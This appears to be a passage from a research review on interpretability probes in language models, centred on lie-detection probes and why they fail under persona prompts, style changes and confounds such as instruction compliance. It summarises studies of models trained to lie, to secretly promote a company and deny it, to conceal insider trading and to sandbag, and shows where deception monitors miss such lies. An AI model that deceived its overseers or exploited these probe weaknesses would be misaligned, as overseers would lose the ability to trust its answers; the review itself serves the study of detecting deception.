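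That matches the distinction between readout weights and patterns. However, the model's text hardly changed. Another language model rated how strongly the text showed the behaviour, and the rating rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 out of 10. For sycophancy, one setting of the difference-in-means direction raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4, but it moved the model's own judgement the opposite way and made the text much less coherent. A researcher who used only one of these measures could reach the wrong conclusion about what the direction controls.

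### Features that detect and features that control

In a language model, the features that respond to a concept in the input may differ from those that put it into the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction would promote most if it acted directly on the model's output.

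The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that are also among those 20. For the output score, the researchers turn the feature up strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens:

output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this was reversed. Features in the layers in between mostly scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

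One feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Turning it up moderately did nothing useful, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

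Choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published SAE scores, but part of that gain comes from their rerun, which scored higher even without selection. Compared with the rerun, selection raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another, while prompting the model scored about 1.07. They did not measure side effects on other labelled concepts, so a high output score shows that a feature is effective for steering but not whether it leaves those concepts unchanged. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering, and suggests adding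 features close to a probe's direction.

Removing features gives similar results. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which features in Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe reduced its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the token. Removing those that contributed only to the token always changed it but barely changed the probe's score. Some separation was likely because each set excluded the features important to the other outcome. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the token in 25% of cases.

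In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and studied a truth probe in the model. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of the answers. Removing the 16 SAE features most aligned with the probe changed only 6%, but removing 16 features chosen for both alignment and activation strength changed 18%. A feature's alignment with the probe is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the answers.

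A related test removed 16 features that were aligned with the probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features clearly affected the answers, but the effect looks more like a shift towards "false" than a change in whether the model answers honestly.

### Checking that a direction is necessary

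A 2026 forum post proposes testing whether a behaviour depends on a probe's direction before relying on the probe for safety. Steering shows at most that the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour. The test for necessity is to project the direction out of every activation, as in a single step of null-space projection, and measure whether the behaviour becomes less common. The post calls this "silencing".

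The removal test sometimes failed for directions that detected and steered well. For refusals in Gemma-2, removing the difference in means raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the logistic regression direction lowered it. For sycophancy in Llama-3, only removing the difference in means worked. The post's explanation is that the difference in means can include a confound, such as formality or sentence length.

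The proposed remedy is to find the direction along which activations vary most within each class, project it out, and refit the difference in means. The researcher keeps the old direction if its cosine with the new one is at least 0.8, and otherwise uses the new one. The researcher then removes the chosen direction and accepts it only if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero. Removing the refitted direction lowered Gemma-2's refusal rate by 17 points. Across 22 tests, the procedure found a working direction in all 17 cases where one was known to exist and gave a warning in the other five.

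This evidence is promising but weak. It comes from one researcher's experiments on two behaviours, and the researcher chose the 0.8 threshold using the same 22 tests. The post also says every direction had an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its table lists 0.49 for one direction in Mistral.

The additive model also suggests that the cosine would miss a confound if A and B overlap completely. B then does not vary within a class, so the refit changes almost nothing, the cosine is close to 1, and the procedure classifies the direction *u* + *v* as free of confounds. If B does vary within each class, it may be the largest source of variation there, and projecting it out removes the tilt.

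*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) raises the more basic objection that removing one direction usually doesn't remove the information. If an activation contains the same label twice, as (*y*, *y*), a probe may use the first number while the model uses the second. Removing the first number then stops the probe from working but doesn't affect the model, even though the model needs the label. If the model uses the first number instead, removing it makes the model's performance collapse, although the label is still available in the second.

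Jiang removed probe directions from the activations of small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In the bracket task, removing the probe's direction could reduce a network's accuracy by almost a third, but a new probe trained on the altered activations was 100% accurate. In two other tasks (tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, and combining a sequence of permutations), removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 5%. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe worked or 100 directions were gone. In these two tasks, this eliminated 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

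Refitting the probe after a removal is a useful addition to the necessity check and takes little compute. But Jiang's repeated removal is null-space projection, which Kumar and colleagues showed can also destroy an overlapping concept. Removing random directions is not a sufficient control for this damage, because they rarely contain much of the overlapping concept. LEACE also removes part of an overlapping concept when the data is skewed.

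### Steering with a tilted direction

The additive model shows why a tilted direction can pass both sufficiency and necessity tests. The table assumes that *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the model reads A along *u* and B along *v*. The last two columns show how much of each concept's original effect remains after a researcher removes the direction.

| Direction | Adding it raises A by | Adding it raises B by | A's effect after removal | B's effect after removal |
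|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *u* + 0.8*v* | 1 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| *v* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tilted direction raises A as much as *u* does, and removing it weakens A considerably, so only the measurements of B reveal the tilt. The removal test looks even better on skewed data, because removing the tilted direction also makes B lower the reading of A by 0.49. An example with both concepts then has a reading of 0.39 − 0.49 = −0.10, so A seems to have disappeared, but an example with only A still has a reading of 0.39. Researchers should therefore measure both concepts in every cell, preferably in the model's output.

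Steering can rule out that a direction lies along *v* alone, because such a direction would not affect A. It can also show that a direction has side effects on B, but not why. The estimate of *u* may be tilted toward *v*, or the network may connect the two concepts in later layers, so that even a perfect estimate of *u* would change B. Refitting the direction on balanced cells and steering again can help distinguish these cases, because a side effect caused by the probe set should disappear.

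## Lie detection probes as a test case

A lie detection probe uses a language model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is true or false. Truth overlaps with unusually many other concepts. In ordinary conversation, a true answer is usually also the more probable one, follows the user's instructions, and matches what the speaker believes. A probe trained on ordinary answers could learn any of these properties instead of truth. Lying was also among the weakest features in the study of feature strength, so a probe will often learn a competing feature instead.

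### Concepts that accompany truth

Some of these overlaps come from the model's training, which rewards honest answers and so makes false ones less probable. Others come from the probe set, because researchers often collect lies by telling the model to lie, which makes the instruction match the label on every example.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) list other correlates that earlier probes tracked, including negation, writing style and scenarios that merely involve deception. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds commonly held beliefs to the list. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that probes trained on one or a few datasets may overfit to such features.

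The wording of an answer can be enough to distinguish lies from honest replies. In one benchmark, a model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues tested directions built from the difference between deceptive and honest roles. When every reply read "I do not know the answer.", their three main directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions.

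They did better with a direction for knowledge. They compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, and wrote the same denials into the model's replies to both, so wording had no co-occurrence gap. This direction scored 0.79 on the identical replies, though the lies and honest denials still answered different questions. It also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not in a small test with Gemma.

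### False answers from a persona

Role-play can separate truth from several of its correlates at once. For example, a model playing a flat-earther gives a false answer that is probable, follows instructions and matches the persona's beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether probes still classify such answers as false.

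They wrote system prompts for 15 personas, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and collected 1,486 yes-or-no questions that these personas would get wrong. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each question twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as the persona, for 8,916 responses in all. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly as the persona. The first author checked the results by hand.

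In this dataset, the system prompt alone predicts the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt. A probe that detected only the persona would score perfectly. The researchers therefore built a second version, called shared-persona prefill, in which they placed both the true and the false answer after the persona prompt, as if the model had written them. In this version, the true answer goes against the persona's instructions and is less probable than the false one.

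### Three datasets with reversed correlations

To find out what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues built three more datasets, each of which reverses one correlation:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that gives points for wrong answers, and nearly all the earlier answers in the conversation are wrong. The wrong answer to the next question is then more probable than the right one in every pair.
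- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes someone with a false belief, such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a number in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it.

In the compliance dataset, every true answer violates the instruction and every false answer follows it, so only two of the four combinations of truth and compliance have examples. Suppose a probe points along *u* + *tv*, where *u* is the direction for truth, *v* is a perpendicular direction for compliance, and *t* is the size of the tilt toward *v*. Relative to the baseline, a true answer then scores ‖*u*‖² and a false one scores *t*‖*v*‖². The AUROC falls below 0.5 when compliance raises the score more than truth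 does.

A perfect AUROC does not rule out a smaller tilt. If *u* and *v* have length 1 and the noise is 0.1, a probe along *u* + 0.5*v* would still score 0.999.

### Results for Llama 3.3 70B

The researchers tested nine earlier linear probes, counting two versions of one of them. The table lists each probe by its training data, with its AUROC on each test.

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
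|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
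| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe that fell from 0.901 to 0.328 is the Did-You-Lie probe, which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained on a model's activations as it answers that follow-up question. Most of the drop must have come from the persona prompt, not from inserting answers that the model would not have written after it. When von Klinski and colleagues placed the same two answers after the helpful assistant's prompt, the probe scored 0.991.

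Seven of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.17 on compliance, so they ranked nearly all the wrong answers above the right ones. Another probe scored 0.956, but it ranked most answers the wrong way round with their own prompts and all of them on persona belief, so it is not a real exception.

However, compliance with a bracket rule does not explain the persona results well. The probe with the lowest compliance score, 0.032, scored 0.901 under the shared prompt, the best of the earlier probes. It also did well under that prompt on both Gemma models, scoring 0.934 and 0.955. Its training set pairs a truthful and a dishonest answer to the same prompt, so the prompt cannot predict the label.

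### Training on reversed examples

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. A third of the training data is true and false statements, and another third is negated ones such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia." In these two parts, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a true statement also follows the instruction. In the remaining third, the system prompt instructs the model to answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, so the true answer violates the instruction. The model assigns the wrong answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

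These forced-opposite questions fill the two missing cells but leave the data unbalanced. Two thirds of the true answers comply, compared with one third of the false ones, so δ for compliance falls from 1 to about 0.33. A difference-in-means probe would still be tilted towards compliance. The new probe is a logistic regression, for which a moderate number of clear counterexamples can be enough to correct the tilt.

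The perfect scores on the three confounder tests are unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. They designed the forced-opposite questions to reverse likelihood and compliance, and two of the tests reverse the same correlations. Persona belief is a somewhat more independent test, since no training example describes a character's private opinion.

The persona dataset is stronger evidence because its questions and prompts are very different from the training data. The largest gain under the shared prompt, from 0.607 to 0.898, came from reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn instead of at the last token of the statement. Adding the chat format lowered the score to 0.885, and adding forced-opposite questions about cities and vocabulary raised it to 0.975. On compliance, the same questions raised the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

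The new probe was weakest on fictional personas. Under the shared prompt, it scored 0.892 for the wizard on Llama but 0.693 on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that training data contains so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

### A confounder that the tests missed

On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the persona answers with their own prompts, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. If the three tested correlates accounted for the failures, this probe should have passed, so von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain.

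The persona belief test may be too mild. Nora's prompt mentions a single false belief and leaves the model free to disagree with it, whereas "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" changes how the model answers everything. After that prompt, "Did you lie?" may effectively mean "Would a conspiracy theorist be lying if they gave this answer?", and for a true answer the reply would be yes.

Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the default assistant consistently says, because a false answer can harm a user whichever persona produced it. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false, and they note that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. By their definition, some of the persona answers might not be lies, and a probe that follows the persona might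 be right.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Telling FIBS*. They trained a model to secretly promote a fictional company to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe distinguished these false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When the system prompt identified the user as a free-tier customer, the model did not promote the company. It still denied having the goal, but the probe rarely classified this denial as false.

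### Changes of writing style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* examined a simpler correlate, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to lie. Probes trained on these answers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new ones. They did much worse when the models also had to write in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot. The average AUROC across styles was 0.76 for the 4B model and 0.49, about chance, for the 27B model. The paper's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the stylistic cues that the probes relied on.

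Adding training examples in four of the styles raised the average on the other four to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The 27B probe used layer 34, where style training added only 0.06, since a probe without it already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. The chance-level result came from layer 27, so comparing it with 0.983 overstates the recovery.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. Depending on the model, 29 to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive still contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie. In the two models tested for this, the probes classified these failed lies as deceptive as reliably as successful ones. The probes may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to lie. Varying the style cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because the instruction still matches the label on every example.

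### Choosing which parts of the activation to use

More varied data is one remedy. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) instead kept the data fixed and restricted which parts of the activation the probe could use. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios and tested them on three other kinds of deception: concealing insider trading in a report, denying it when asked, and deliberately underperforming on a task (sandbagging).

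They first found the top 100 principal components of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each test set, a greedy search added whichever component most improved the probe's score on that set, until further additions barely helped. The search selected 8 to 15 components. They always trained the probe's weights on the role-play data.

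| AUROC | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the whole activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Greedy search needs labels from the test domain, so its scores show what is possible, not what to expect on an unknown kind of lie. To do without those labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The language model then rated how likely the component was to help with other kinds of deception. It gave a high rating to a contrast between denying and giving details, for instance, and a low one to medical vocabulary. The 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and greedy search for insider trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging. (On the denial task, the ordinary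 probe already scored 0.874, which left little to gain.)

The extra information comes from judging what each part of the activation means, as with SHIFT, which removes features that people judge irrelevant. The components with the largest weights in the ordinary probe did not transfer better than the whole activation. No component appeared in the greedy selections for all three test sets, so the study does not show that one small set works for every kind of deception. It also covers only one model and one training set.

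### Narrow data or no single direction

Researchers disagree about why lie detection probes transfer poorly. One explanation is that models have a general direction for truth or deception, but narrow training data tilts probes away from it. The other is that different kinds of deception have different directions, so no single linear probe can detect them all.

Poor transfer between two datasets fits both explanations. Suppose truth has one direction *u*, compliance has direction *v*, and true answers always comply in dataset 1 and never do in dataset 2. A difference-in-means probe would then point along *u* + *v* when trained on dataset 1 and along *u* − *v* when trained on dataset 2. Or each dataset could have its own truth direction, *u*₁ or *u*₂. The table gives AUROCs for the two cases, with perpendicular directions of length 1 and noise of 0.3.

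| Probe and test | One direction, opposite overlaps | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on dataset 1, tested on 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trained on both, tested on either | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Trained on both, tested on a third kind of lie | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Only the last row clearly distinguishes between the explanations. A probe trained on both datasets can succeed on both by adding up separate directions, so researchers need to test it on a kind of lie that was not in its training data.

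Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the pattern in the first two rows. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and ethics, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on statements made after a prompt to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. In a smaller model, steering along most of the specific directions made it favour correct answers more, while steering along the general one made it favour them less. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, without being a direction the model itself uses.

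That general direction cannot represent literal truth alone. When a model pretends to be dishonest, Ying and colleagues count its true statements as lies, because they violate what the user expects. Von Klinski and colleagues would count the false statements as lies instead, so the two studies could disagree about whether the same probe is general.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* argues against a single direction, partly because a probe restricted to the top principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. This is weaker evidence than the failures to transfer, because the top component is the direction along which activations vary most, regardless of the labels. The ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. In the transfer tests at 27B, a probe trained on role-play lies scored 0.22 on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. But unrelated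 directions would give about 0.5, and a score that far below chance suggests that the two datasets share some feature whose relation to the label is reversed, which narrow data can produce.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest argument for several directions. They trained 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B and found that the pair of honest and dishonest instructions used in training explained 71% of the differences in performance, while the choice of facts in the training statements explained 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Across ten test sets, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797.

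Picking the best of many probes after seeing the results inflates the average somewhat. But when Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of a test set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Results on synthetic data were more mixed. The probe designed for a type of deception beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 types but ranked among the top three on only eight. The researchers acknowledge that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent. The effect of the instructions also fits the narrow-data explanation, since the instructions are part of the probe's training data.

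Al Zami and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the test in the table's last row. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on new examples from it and 0.732 on five other datasets. Training on five datasets and testing on the sixth raised the average on unseen datasets to 0.850, or 0.915 without the false denials of knowledge. Broader data closed about half the gap, although the larger number of examples may have contributed. More variety did not always help, since a direction based on 150 varied role-play questions did worse than one based on the best single group of questions.

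Models trained to lie are a harder test. Cooney and colleagues built 13 of them, and their Did-You-Lie probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell to 0.65, from more than 0.8 on prompted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained probes on 152,980 examples from a varied dataset, balanced between true and false. These probes had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of eight models trained to lie, and seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues. In a separate test on hidden sabotage, performance was still improving at the largest training set size. These results support the narrow-data explanation, but not necessarily a single direction, because the probe in the test on trained liars was a small nonlinear network. Asking the model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", worked about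 as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908.
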